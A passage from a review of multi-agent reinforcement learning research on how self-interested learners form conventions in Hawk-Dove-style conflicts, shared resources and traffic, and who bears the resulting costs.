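The average still moves towards 2/3, but more slowly when the learners differ. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) derives a general equation for how the whole distribution of Cross learners changes. The replicator equation is the special case in which all the learners start with the same probabilities.

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated this case with 200,000 agents that learned by policy gradient and met a new random partner at each step. The payoffs were 2 for taking the resource, 1 for sharing it, 0 for yielding and a negative number for fighting. The average probability of playing Hawk settled at the mixed equilibrium, but most agents became nearly pure Hawks or nearly pure Doves. After 10,000 steps, it was unclear whether the rest would follow. Hawks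 still meet and fight other Hawks, so this division into roles does not work as a convention for avoiding fights.

Bouteiller and colleagues also tested LOLA, a method in which each agent anticipates how its own behaviour will affect its opponent's next learning step. A single LOLA policy playing against itself chose Hawk 70% of the time, more than the equilibrium share, and this lowered its payoff. In the large population, however, the average again reached the mixed equilibrium. When half the agents used LOLA and half used ordinary policy gradient, each group made up half of the Hawks and half of the Doves, so anticipating others' learning did not make agents more likely to get the better role.

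Both methods used exact gradients calculated from the opponent's probabilities. An independent learner would see only the reward from one encounter, so its learning would be noisier. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the agreement with equilibrium to random matching. They argue that if the same pairs always met, each pair would end up with one Hawk and one Dove, and the population average would be 50% Hawk.

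A role cue lets randomly paired learners reach a convention if each learner keeps a separate probability of playing Hawk in each role. If p is now the average probability that owners play Hawk, and q is the average for intruders, the equations for the fixed pair apply to the whole population. A population that starts at p = 0.70 and q = 0.60 reaches Bourgeois, and one that starts at p = 0.60 and q = 0.70 reaches anti-Bourgeois.

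### How small samples can prevent a convention

Agents that judge their actions on very little evidence may not reach a convention, even with a role cue. The usual convergence result, which covers the replicator equation, assumes that the action with the higher average payoff becomes more common. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if newcomers rely on small samples, the population can instead end up in an inefficient mixed state.

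In one version of the model, each newcomer tries Hawk k times and Dove k times, then permanently adopts whichever earned more. Suppose k = 2 and the population follows Bourgeois, except that a small fraction ε of owners play Dove and the same fraction of intruders play Hawk. A new intruder who tries Hawk usually meets two Hawks and averages −1. But with a probability of about 2ε, one of the two owners plays Dove. The newcomer then averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 from Hawk, compared with 0 from playing Dove against two Hawks, so it adopts Hawk.

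New owners make the opposite mistake. A new owner who tests Hawk against two intruders also averages 1.5 if one of them fights back. That is less than the 2 from sharing, so the owner adopts Dove. Newcomers in each role therefore break the convention about twice as often as agents in the other role did, and the convention breaks down. The population settles at about 58% Hawk in both roles, with an average payoff of about 1 instead of 2.

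Arigapudi and colleagues also studied newcomers who know the payoffs, observe a sample of opponents and choose the best reply to what they saw. If all newcomers observe the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, the population reaches one of the two conventions from almost any starting point. Mixed sample sizes can change this, and more information can make a convention less stable. When V/C = 0.25, both conventions are stable if three-quarters of newcomers observe one opponent and the rest observe two. If the rest observe three instead, both conventions become unstable, because these newcomers are more likely to see an exception and a single exception is still enough to change their behaviour.

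Across 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes, newcomers reached a convention in 90% of cases when they observed opponents' actions, but in only about half when they compared payoffs. A reinforcement learner also compares payoffs, but it normally keeps updating, and with a small step size it averages over many encounters. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that agents that react strongly to a few rewards will form conventions, but it does not show that reinforcement learners in general fail to form them.

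### What the convergence guarantees require

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, add one term to Cross learning. At every step, the learner also moves its probabilities slightly towards a fixed mixture c, with a strength M. For the first learner in the Hawk-Dove game, the equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 3q) + M(c − p)

This stops the learner from abandoning an action completely. Bauer and colleagues proved three things about the algorithm:

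- **It follows the equation for any fixed length of time.** The chance of a noticeable deviation goes to zero as the step size does. Payoffs must be bounded and non-negative, which adding a constant can ensure in any finite game.
- **It can approach a unique mixed equilibrium.** The equilibrium must remain attracting when M is small, and M and the step size must be small enough for the desired accuracy. The learners then return close to the equilibrium infinitely often, but may wander away in between.
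- **It approaches equilibrium in every "stable" game.** In these games, a change in everyone's strategies never raises the payoffs of the actions that are becoming more common relative to those that are becoming rarer. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss belong to this class.

The Hawk-Dove game between two learners is not stable in this sense. If one learner fights more and the other yields more, each change makes the other more rewarding, so the third guarantee does not apply, though the first still does. Bauer and colleagues had also shown that a small M does not destabilise an equilibrium that is stable under the replicator equation. A pair that starts at 0.70 and 0.60 should therefore come close to fixed roles with high probability if its steps are small enough. With M = 0.05 and c = 1/2, one learner then plays Hawk about 98.7% of the time and the other about 2.5%. Their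 starting point determines which convention they approach.

The guarantees for Q-learning are less secure. Bloembergen and colleagues cite two proofs that frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which makes larger updates to rarely chosen actions, converges near equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if exploration gradually decreases. Bauer and colleagues object that nobody has rigorously proved that the algorithm, with its random rewards, follows the equation behind those proofs.

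In their simulations, frequency-adjusted Q-learning reached the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors with three actions, but some runs missed it with five or nine. Different settings might have fixed this. Mutation-bias learning reached the equilibrium in all three versions, though it needed about 900,000 steps with nine actions. In a three-player version of matching pennies, every algorithm they tested ended up circling the equilibrium. The proofs don't cover sequential games, where one action affects the next situation, so they don't apply to most of the driving and resource-harvesting environments in which researchers train learning agents.

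## Which conventions do self-interested learners reach in two-party conflicts?

In a 2011 test by Sugawara, cars learning to share a narrow road formed a lasting convention only if waiting was clearly better than blocking the road. Twenty cars travelled in each direction round a ring road with four narrow stretches, and each car learned by reinforcement from its own payoffs. If two cars both proceeded or both waited, they had to choose again.

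Each simulated society contained one type of car. Every type got 3 for proceeding while the other car stayed and −5 if both proceeded, but the types differed in their payoffs for staying:

| Type of car | Stays while the other proceeds | Both stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Moderate** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Selfish** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Generous** | 3 | −0.5 |
| **Self-centred** | −5 | −0.5 |

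Lap times, averaged over 1,000 trials, fell as the cars learned, except among self-centred cars. Shorter laps mean the cars were settling their conflicts faster. Sugawara did not report which direction's cars usually waited, so we can't tell whether one side bore most of the delay.

The payoffs may explain why self-centred cars were the exception. When the other car is going to proceed, a selfish car loses 0.5 by staying. If it proceeds, it loses 5 and can win back at most 3 in the next round, so it should stay. A self-centred car loses 5 either way, so it should proceed whenever it expects to get its way in the next round.

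In *Emergence of Conventions in Conflict Situations in Complex Agent Network Environments*, Sugawara (2014) later found that self-centred agents can form conventions but don't keep them. In this version, 10,000 agents each played only against their neighbours in a network. They learned what to do separately for each side, left or right, and for each round of a standoff. They acted at random 5% of the time. Sugawara counted a convention as established when more than 90% of agents agreed on which side should go first.

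Agents in most of the networks settled nearly every conflict in one round, and the side that got priority varied from trial to trial. But in one network of self-centred agents, a convention began to form after about 120,000 time steps and then broke up. Others then formed and broke up, with priority passing from one side to the other. Sugawara traced the break-ups to what the agents had learned about the second round of a standoff, an explanation that fits the payoffs. While a convention lasted, the agents on the side without priority bore the cost.

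Sugawara reports in *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* that "indecisive" agents, which are generous about losing out, make a society unstable, while selfish agents with a clear ranking of outcomes make it stable and efficient. This is surprising if the indecisive agents resemble the generous cars in the table, because a generous car has more to lose than any other type by refusing to yield (it gets −5 instead of 3). But it gets 3 in either role, so it may have little reason to settle into one.

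### Why visitors win on changing networks

In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), Michael Foley and colleagues simulated agents that, unlike Sugawara's, could choose whom they met. In each round, every agent visits one other agent and the two play a Hawk-Dove game. Much like the urn learner described earlier, the agents learn by adding weight to whatever brought them a payoff. Each keeps separate weights for whom to visit, how to behave as a visitor and how to behave as a host. Hosts cannot choose who visits them.

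If we think of the host as the owner, an agent that fights at home and yields when visiting follows the Bourgeois convention. The reverse is the anti-Bourgeois convention, which Foley and colleagues call the "paradoxical" solution. The main simulations ran 20 agents for a million rounds, with a 1% chance of a random choice. Old experience faded by 1% with each update.

When agents visited random hosts and the payoffs were the same for both roles, the runs split evenly between the two conventions, as theory predicts for a neutral cue. When agents also learned whom to visit, anti-Bourgeois became by far the most common outcome. Populations of up to 2,000 agents behaved similarly.

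The bias towards anti-Bourgeois usually develops in stages:

1. By chance, one agent starts to play Dove as a host. Visitors who play Hawk against it get the highest payoff, so they return more often and become more aggressive as visitors.
2. The Dove host becomes a hub with many visitors. Most of them play Hawk, so the host does better to keep yielding than to fight.
3. A hub tries visiting another hub. It finds a host that yields, so it learns to play Hawk as a visitor while still playing Dove at home.
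4. The rest of the population learns the same rule, and visits spread out again because every host now yields.

A host that fights, by contrast, drives visitors towards hosts that yield, so few agents get much practice at yielding away from home. Random choices help hubs find each other. Without random choices, the population usually stays in a mixed state, in which a few hubs follow the anti-Bourgeois rule among themselves and the other agents play Hawk when they visit the hubs.

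Once everyone follows the anti-Bourgeois convention, the host yields in each meeting and bears the loss. Each agent makes one visit per round and receives one on average, so the losses roughly even out. They are less even while there are hubs, because a hub has many visitors and yields to each of them. In one of the simulated games, an agent gets 1 for taking the resource, 0.6 for sharing, 0.2 for yielding and 0 for fighting. This is the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 6 on a different scale. A hub with 19 visitors would earn 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 per round from hosting, while each visitor earns 1 from its visit. But if yielding were worth 0, as on the original scale, the hub would earn nothing from hosting. So we can't tell whether a hub is worse off than its visitors without knowing what yielding is worth to the host.

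Anti-Bourgeois remained common even when the payoffs moderately favoured Bourgeois. Biologists rarely observe this convention, perhaps because real territories are scarce. The model leaves out scarcity, since a host that yields either keeps its territory or can easily find another. Foley and colleagues conclude that animals probably defend territories because holding one is valuable in itself, not merely because ownership is a convenient way to avoid fights.

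### Pairs that learn together

When the same two learners meet repeatedly, theory predicts that one gains a lasting privilege. Aryaman Reddi and Glenn Vinnicombe observed this in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025). In their experiment, two agents have to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. Each agent is a Q-learner with its own neural network. It gets a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a large penalty for colliding or leaving by the wrong edge, and a small penalty for every step.

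When the agents started face to face, one learned to go straight and the other to step aside first. When their paths crossed at right angles, one went straight and the other waited. In both layouts, the agent that happened to find the reward first got the direct route, and the other had to detour or wait. This was a small loss compared with a collision, but it fell on the same agent every time. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding each other. They did not report how many times they repeated the training, so the experiment shows that this outcome can occur but not how often it does.

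An earlier experiment provides stronger statistical evidence. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents each using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much an agent's behaviour changes in each update. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played one round of Chicken, also called the Hawk-Dove game. A player got 5 for taking the resource, 0 for sharing, −2 for yielding and −10 for a fight. Each agent had its own neural network and could observe only which opponent it was facing.

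Pairs settled into stable relationships in which one agent mostly played Hawk and the other mostly played Dove. Rachum and colleagues ran further experiments that limited what agents could observe, and found that these relationships depended on agents' ability to recognise their opponents. Agents therefore used an opponent's identity as the cue for which role to play. Which agent became dominant seemed arbitrary, and the 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies.

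Only 17 of these 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If an independent coin toss had decided who dominated in each pair, we'd expect about 98% to contain one, because only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies have no cycle. Cycles were probably rare because each agent uses the same neural network against every opponent, so learning to fight one makes it more likely to fight the others.

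This makes the costs less equal. If subordinates always yield, the top agent averages 5 per meeting and the bottom agent averages −2. In the mixed equilibrium, players fight 5/13 of the time and average about −0.77. The second-lowest agent dominates one opponent and averages −0.6, so only the bottom agent does worse under the hierarchy than in the mixed equilibrium.

### Do pairs learn to take turns?

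A pair could take turns to avoid fighting without one player always losing out. Researchers have studied this with the "Battle of the Exes", in which two players choose between a larger and a smaller reward and get nothing if they choose the same one. In one version, the rewards are 3 and 2, so players who alternate each average 2.5 per round, instead of one always getting 3 and the other 2.

*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) distinguishes two forms of the game. In the "ballistic" form, both players commit to a choice in advance. In the "dynamic" form, they move towards the rewards and can change course until one of them arrives. Human pairs take turns more often in the dynamic form, apparently because each can see where the other is heading.

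*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments with artificial learners. In one from 2018, independent Q-learners settled into stable, deterministic strategies, but only with certain learning and exploration settings. In another, learners that gave extra weight to their own losses settled faster in the ballistic form and learned to alternate in the dynamic form. These learners were still self-interested, because they gave no weight to the other party's losses.

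A pair can settle into stable behaviour without taking turns. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) placed simulated robots in the same game, with 25 pairs in each of four conditions. It counted a convention as established once both agents' choice probabilities had converged. A pair in which the same robot always gets the larger reward would meet this criterion, as would a pair that alternates.

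Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that most of these studies did not compare learners with agents that act at random. They made that comparison in a game with a single prize, which an agent wins only by reaching it alone. Two Q-learners with no memory of the previous episode scored 20% worse than random play on one strict measure of turn-taking. Across their experiments, measures that compare the agents' total rewards often gave fairness scores above 0.9 and did not reveal the poor turn-taking.

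With these payoffs, two agents have little reason to form any convention. An agent gets 0 if it holds back and the other wins, and also 0 if both arrive together, so it loses nothing by competing every time, much like a self-centred car on the narrow road. In the Battle of the Exes, by contrast, an agent that gives way still gets the smaller reward, so giving way is easier to learn.

### Giving way at a junction

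Drivers at a junction can use order of arrival to decide who goes and who yields. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars with PPO on maps that included real junctions. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with small penalties for abrupt driving and for distance still to go. After training at one real junction, the cars respected the earlier arrival's right of way, letting it leave the junction first, in 85.25 ± 8.9% of cases.

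This looks like the Bourgeois convention, with the first arrival as owner, but it is weak evidence about self-interested learners. The stated training objective was the sum of every car's return, which counts the waiting car's delay in full. All the cars also used the same neural network, and during training a "critic" that evaluated their behaviour received all of their observations.

The percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a car that reaches a junction well before another will usually leave first even if the two ignore each other. But the percentage rose during training, which suggests that learning contributed. The car that arrives later has to wait, but the same network drives every car and the order of arrival varies, so no car is always the one that waits.

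Pal and colleagues also gave the cars a traffic signal with no preset meaning. The cars learned to treat one of its values as a stop signal, and they obeyed it more often when there were more cars or their sensors were less reliable. A lone car did not need the signal. The signal works like the traffic light in Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

### Traffic rules chosen by a stability test

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, studied junctions using a central program rather than training each car. The program monitors simulated traffic, identifies situations in which cars collide, and assigns different rules to different cars. For two cars meeting at a junction, the candidate rules are never to give way, always to give way, to give way to the right, and to give way to the left. The program measures the average reward from each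 rule and makes the more successful rules more common, using a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

A car gets 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. Suppose everyone gives way to the right, and each car is on the left in half of its meetings. A car that follows the rule gets 0.7 on the left and 1 on the right, so it averages 0.85. Each alternative earns less:

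- A car that always gives way averages 0.7.
- A car that never gives way averages 0.5, because it collides whenever it is on the left.
- A car that gives way to the left averages 0.35. It collides when it is on the left and stops needlessly when it is on the right.

Giving way to the right is therefore evolutionarily stable, and by symmetry so is giving way to the left. Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. When one of two cars had to stop, the population adopted "give way to the right" in 49% of cases and "give way to the left" in 51%. When there was an accident ahead and both cars had to stop, every population learned that both should give way.

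In populations that have neither of the one-sided rules, a car that never gives way earns 1 minus the share of such cars with these rewards, while one that always gives way earns 0.7. The two rules therefore do equally well when 30% of the cars never give way. Morales and colleagues instead describe a stable mix in which half the cars never give way and half always do.

Morales and colleagues' rewards rank the outcomes in the same order as those in Reddi and Vinnicombe's later experiment: going straight is best, avoiding the other agent is worse and colliding is worst. In both cases, one party goes and the other gives way, and chance determines which convention they adopt. Each of Morales and colleagues' cars can meet another from either side, so the same rule sometimes favours it and sometimes doesn't. But Reddi and Vinnicombe's two agents always met each other, so the same one had to give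 way every time.

Pal and colleagues' cars used order of arrival instead of side. That rule would also pass the stability test with these rewards if both cars could tell which arrived first, but it was not among the central program's candidates. The test can show which candidate rules would last, but cars with other information might find different rules.

### How closely does learning match the predictions?

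When learners can't choose their partners, their behaviour often matches the evolutionary predictions. Foley and colleagues' agents split evenly between Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, as predicted, when they visited random hosts, but not when they could choose whom to visit. In the Hawk-Dove game without roles, Bouteiller and colleagues found that a single policy trained against itself by ordinary policy gradient reached the mixed equilibrium from any starting point. Their LOLA policy did not, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the payoffs.

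No published experiment appears to make this comparison when learners discount the costs they impose on others. A simple test would be to train randomly paired agents on their own payoff plus w times the other's, and let them see who is the owner. In the earlier example with V = 4 and C = 2, intruders should switch from fighting to yielding as w rises past 1/3. Without a role cue, the share of Hawks should fall as w rises. Researchers who study driving have added others' delay to agents' rewards, but this did not change the selfish equilibrium in one routing game in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025).

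Sugawara's five types of car come closest to such a test. A normal car gets −0.5 for staying while the other car gets 3 for proceeding. If the normal car gave weight w to the other car's payoff, staying would be worth −0.5 + 3w. The moderate car's payoff of 0.5 for staying then corresponds to w = 1/3, the generous car's 3 to a weight slightly above 1, and the self-centred car's −5 to w = −1.5, or strong spite. On this reading, cars with no concern for others still learned to settle conflicts faster, and only spiteful cars did not.

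The comparison is rough because a real weight would also change the other payoffs. For example, a collision would be worth −5(1 + w) instead of −5. Sugawara also had a different reason for the moderate car's payoff: a car that waits may be able to go next.

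## Who bears the costs when many learners share a resource?

In a two-party conflict, taking the resource harms one identifiable rival, but in a larger group everyone may bear a little of the loss. Suppose twelve agents harvest the same orchard, and each apple picked today reduces the later harvest by six. A single owner would leave the apple. If the twelve share the later harvest equally, the picker gains 1 and loses only 0.5, so a self-interested agent picks it and the other eleven lose 5.5 between them. An agent would leave the apple if w, the weight it gives to others' losses, were above 1/11.

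If every agent picks apples, they may run out. An agent can protect the remaining apples by keeping rivals away, but this leaves the rivals with less. Whether this becomes a convention depends on the best reply to an aggressive rival. In the Hawk-Dove game, the best reply is to yield, so one side can keep bearing the loss. In some shared-resource games, yielding is worse than fighting back, so no stable convention can leave the loss with one side.

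### Removing a rival

Much of this work starts from two 2017 studies by the AI company DeepMind. The first, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), introduced Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple brings a reward of 1 and grows back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits bring no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Each player was an independent Q-learner with its own neural network.

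After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. If apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, neither gained anything by removing the other.

More patient players were more aggressive in Gathering, because aiming and firing take time now and the extra apples come later. In the taking rule discussed earlier, patience (a high time discount factor δ) helped sustain restraint, because a party that broke the rule lost future benefits. Patience therefore favours whichever behaviour has the delayed reward, whether that is restraint or attack.

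Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful players trained in abundance against aggressive players trained in scarcity, and recorded their average rewards. When the rewards formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive players keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so it would do better to fire back. A rule that lets only one player fire would therefore not last. The matches tested players against unfamiliar opponents but kept their behaviour fixed, so they don't show how a learner would adapt to a new partner.

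### A resource that can run out

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) extended this design to twelve independent learners and an orchard they could destroy. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain nearby. The chance is 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A hit removes an agent for 25 steps, and the orchard resets after 1,000 steps. Agents are still rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves.

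A group's total harvest doesn't reveal who went without, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures. Efficiency is the group's harvest per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is early if they strip the orchard. Peace is the average number of agents still in play. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If agent i collects Rᵢ apples and there are N agents, then

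equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

This is 1 if everyone collects the same amount. With twelve agents, it falls to 1/12 if one agent collects everything.

At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. By about episode 900 they harvested so well that they began to strip the orchard, and at the worst point the apples ran out about halfway through each episode. The agents then collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

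The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. At first they fired the beam when apples were scarce, and later they also fired it when apples were plentiful. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the orchard survived and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. Removing rivals thus prevented depletion, but the removed agents lost the chance to harvest while they were out of play.

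Whether the same agents kept losing depended on the map. Perolat and colleagues compared an open map with maps where walls divided the orchard into regions. Harvests were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which an agent could defend. The agent that first learned to harvest successfully eventually lost its lead if the regions were equally rich, but if one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

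In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It held a small territory, kept it well stocked and collected more than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. But this advantage came from having the only beam, so it is not evidence of a convention.

A rule that agents stay out of each other's territories would resemble the Bourgeois convention, but Perolat and colleagues did not test whether an intruder would do best to stay out. They compared agents that fired with agents that didn't, in groups with different numbers of each. Late in training, an agent did better by firing, whatever the others did. The only equilibrium was for all twelve to fire, although the group would have collected the most if five had fired and seven had not. Because there was no other equilibrium, universal firing is not a convention in Young's sense.

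### Shared electricity demand

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, study learners that each schedule a household's appliances. Each learner pays for electricity, whose price rises with total demand, plus an inconvenience cost for running an appliance away from its preferred time. Over 130 test days with six self-interested learners, the highest cost was more than double the highest under the best central schedule.

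In a simple example, two consumers prefer the same start time. If both use it, each pays $500. If one moves ten hours later, it pays $250 for electricity and bears $300 in inconvenience, while the other pays only $250. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the consumer that moved would save $50 by moving back, so a convention that always makes the same consumer move would break down. Without such a convention, both consumers bear the cost of crowding equally, at $500 each.

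Taking turns could make both consumers better off. Perera and colleagues simplify the costs so that each consumer has a cost of 1 if both use the preferred time. If only one moves, it has a cost of 1 + p and the other has none, with p between 0 and 1. With discount factor δ, a consumer that moves on the first day and every second day after has a total discounted cost of (1 + p)/(1 − δ²), compared with 1/(1 − δ) if neither ever moves. The consumer that moves first therefore gains from taking turns only if p is less than δ.

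This condition does not guarantee that a population will start taking turns. When Perera and colleagues simulated the replicator equation at p = 0.5, most runs ended without turn-taking at δ = 0.51, though more runs reached turn-taking at δ = 0.95.

They also gave learners a bonus for accepting a cost that helped others, provided that both their own costs and the group's were below average. Two learners with this bonus began to alternate. In replicator simulations that paired consumers who had the bonus with consumers who didn't, both did better than if nobody had it. At low values of δ, however, consumers without the bonus gained more, because those with it were more likely to give way first and so bear the cost of starting coordination.

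### Agents with different tastes

Conventions are easier to sustain when everyone gains from following the same rule, even if they disagree about which rule it should be. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, placed 24 independent learners in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent received a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster the more common their colour was, and agents could replant unripe berries in a different colour. Every agent therefore gained if one colour dominated, but gained most if that colour was its favourite.

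In the longest simulations, eleven agents preferred red, and three smaller groups of five, four and four agents each preferred a different colour. Each group began by planting its own colour. The blue group later switched to planting red, and the yellow group followed. Agents in the smaller groups were helping to create a field where they would get a reward of 1 per berry while the red group got 2. Köster and colleagues saw similar shifts when they repeated the training from other random starting points.

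Köster and colleagues measure how far a convention has formed by comparing the mix of colours planted with the mix expected if every agent planted only its favourite. For these groups, the expected mix is 46% red, 21% the favourite colour of the group of five, and 17% the favourite of each group of four. A large departure from this mix shows that some agents are planting colours they don't prefer, but it doesn't show that doing so is their best option.

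Köster and colleagues therefore also proved that a field of a single colour is an equilibrium under certain assumptions. Let F(x) be the ripening rate of a colour that covers a share x of the field, and suppose one agent can convert at most a small share m to its favourite. Converting does not pay as long as the agent values its favourite less than

(F(1) − F(1 − m)) / F(m)

times as much as the dominant colour. The numerator is the loss in ripening of the dominant colour, and F(m) is the ripening rate of the new one. Because ripening speeds up steeply as a colour spreads, a small patch of the favourite ripens too slowly to be worth planting.

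The learners rarely reached a single-colour field, though. They usually stopped planting once one colour covered about 58% of the field, because each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. The proof doesn't cover these mixed fields. When Köster and colleagues started training with an all-yellow field and four equal groups, the agents learned to leave it yellow, as the proof predicts.

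The largest group's favourite colour did not always prevail. With groups of 16 and 8, the smaller group could shift the field towards its colour if its members valued their favourite much more strongly than the larger group valued theirs. With four equal groups, the brightest colour prevailed. A convention can therefore favour a group because of how the agents' vision works, even if that group has no more to gain than the others.

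Letting agents remove each other prevented collapse in the orchard but made the berry field less uniform, probably because the orchard had too many harvesters, while the berry field needed more agents to plant the same colour.

Köster and colleagues also tested changing partners by training 12 neural networks with different tastes and filling the 24 places at random in each episode. The agents' convention was a habit learned over many episodes, and they kept to it even when the mix of agents present favoured a different colour. A habit can still be a convention if each agent does best by following it while the others do.

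### When predictability burdens a minority

A minority can also end up doing work that doesn't match its skills. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpi and Cunningham, 2023) simulates producers who gather wood or stone and sell it to a buyer. A sale succeeds only if the buyer correctly guesses which material the producer is selling. The buyer sees the producer's group label and individual code. Most members of the "Wood" group are good at chopping wood, but a minority are good at mining stone. The "Stone" group is the reverse.

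Tang and colleagues ran 900 simulations with groups of different sizes and compositions. When the buyer guessed at random, minority members kept to the work they were skilled in. When the buyer learned to predict, they spent slightly more time on the majority's work than on their own, though this varied widely. The buyer's learning raised the average reward of the majority and of the whole group, but lowered the minority's. Conformity was more common in larger populations, where it is harder for a buyer to learn about each individual. As in bargaining models with coloured tags, a visible label helped one group and harmed another.

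A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Producers succeed 95% of the time at their own skill and 15% at the other, and they sell two units for one point. Suppose that the buyer always expects wood from the Wood group. The average points per 100 steps are then:

| | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| **Either skill, buyer guesses at random** | 24 |
| **Wood specialist, buyer expects wood** | 32 |
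| **Stone specialist who switches to wood** | 7 |
| **Stone specialist who keeps offering stone** | 0 |
| **Either specialist who builds houses instead** | 54 |

If nine in ten members are wood specialists, the group's average from sales rises from 24 to about 30, even though the minority's falls from 24 to 7. A stone specialist still does better by switching to wood than by continuing to offer stone. Switching also makes the buyer's expectation correct, so the buyer has no reason to learn who the specialists are.

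The last row complicates this explanation. A house needs one unit of each material and earns 15 points. These producers fail at building 95% of the time but lose no materials when they fail. If the published numbers are right, a minority member would do much better by building than by conforming. Yet only 1.7% of minority members' actions were attempts to build.

The pattern appeared across many simulations, so it was not an accident of one training run. But it may not be a convention in the strict sense, since the minority seems to have overlooked a better option. Members with the same skill and group label shared a neural network, so the study shows how a type of agent adapts but not what one member could gain by breaking the norm alone.

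### Teaching newcomers their rank

The dominance hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues observed fit the definition of a convention better. The dominant agent usually fights back if a subordinate stops yielding, so neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members. They took some agents from a trained population of six and replaced the rest with untrained newcomers. With only two experienced agents left, the four newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the relationships among the agents they replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is surprising because the experienced agents took no part in meetings between newcomers. The explanation is probably that each newcomer uses the same network against everyone, so one that learns to fight experienced agents who yield to it also fights other newcomers more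 often.

A newcomer can therefore inherit a low rank from the previous holder of its position, without having lost any contest itself. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, however, agents kept a rank for a while and then moved to another. Faster learning might spread the losses over more agents, although Rachum and colleagues did not measure this.

### Tolerated theft

Biologists use the term "tolerated theft" when an animal lets others take food because the food isn't worth defending. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) reports something similar among agents that cannot attack each other. Four independent learners gather fruit and greens by day and stay near a campfire at night to avoid a penalty for darkness. Eating both foods in the same step earns a reward of 1 and eating only one earns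 0.1, so agents with different foods can gain by trading. To trade, two agents each drop some food and then swap places.

In four of five training runs, the agents formed two trading pairs. In the fifth, one agent gathered both foods for itself, two shared a patch of fruit, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. The agent with the greens dropped some for one of the fruit gatherers, then traded with the other while the first was collecting the dropped greens.

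To test whether the gift served a purpose, Garbus and Pollack took control of the giver and withheld the gift. The agent that usually received it then stood in the way and disrupted the trade. The giver loses only a little by giving, because it gives up some of its surplus to protect a more valuable exchange. The test is direct evidence of how another agent responds to a deviation, though Garbus and Pollack did not report how much the giver lost by withholding the gift.

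The behaviour appeared in every test of the fully trained agents from that run. It also appeared in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

When Garbus and Pollack made a trading agent try to cheat its partner, the partner always took back its food. Outsiders managed to steal from seven of the eight pairs, although some pairs then stopped trading. When the researchers kept the usual partners away from the campfire, some agents traded almost as much with a new partner, while others did not trade at all because they had learned only a routine with one partner.

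## Can changed rewards or sanctions make learners count the costs they impose?

A learner rewarded only for its own gains has no direct reason to spare others, but designers can give it one. They can add other agents' payoffs to its reward, or charge it for the losses it causes. Other agents can also punish it. A signal that everyone sees can help agents take turns without changing their rewards at all. These mechanisms need different information and affect the equilibria differently:

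| | What the agent or its trainer must observe | Effect on the equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding others' payoffs** | What the others get | Can change them |
| **Charging marginal cost** | What the others get, and what they would have got without the agent | Same as adding others' payoffs |
| **Sanctions** | Who punishes whom, and for what | Can create new ones or help select an existing one |
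| **Shared signal** | The signal | Can add coordinated ones but removes none |

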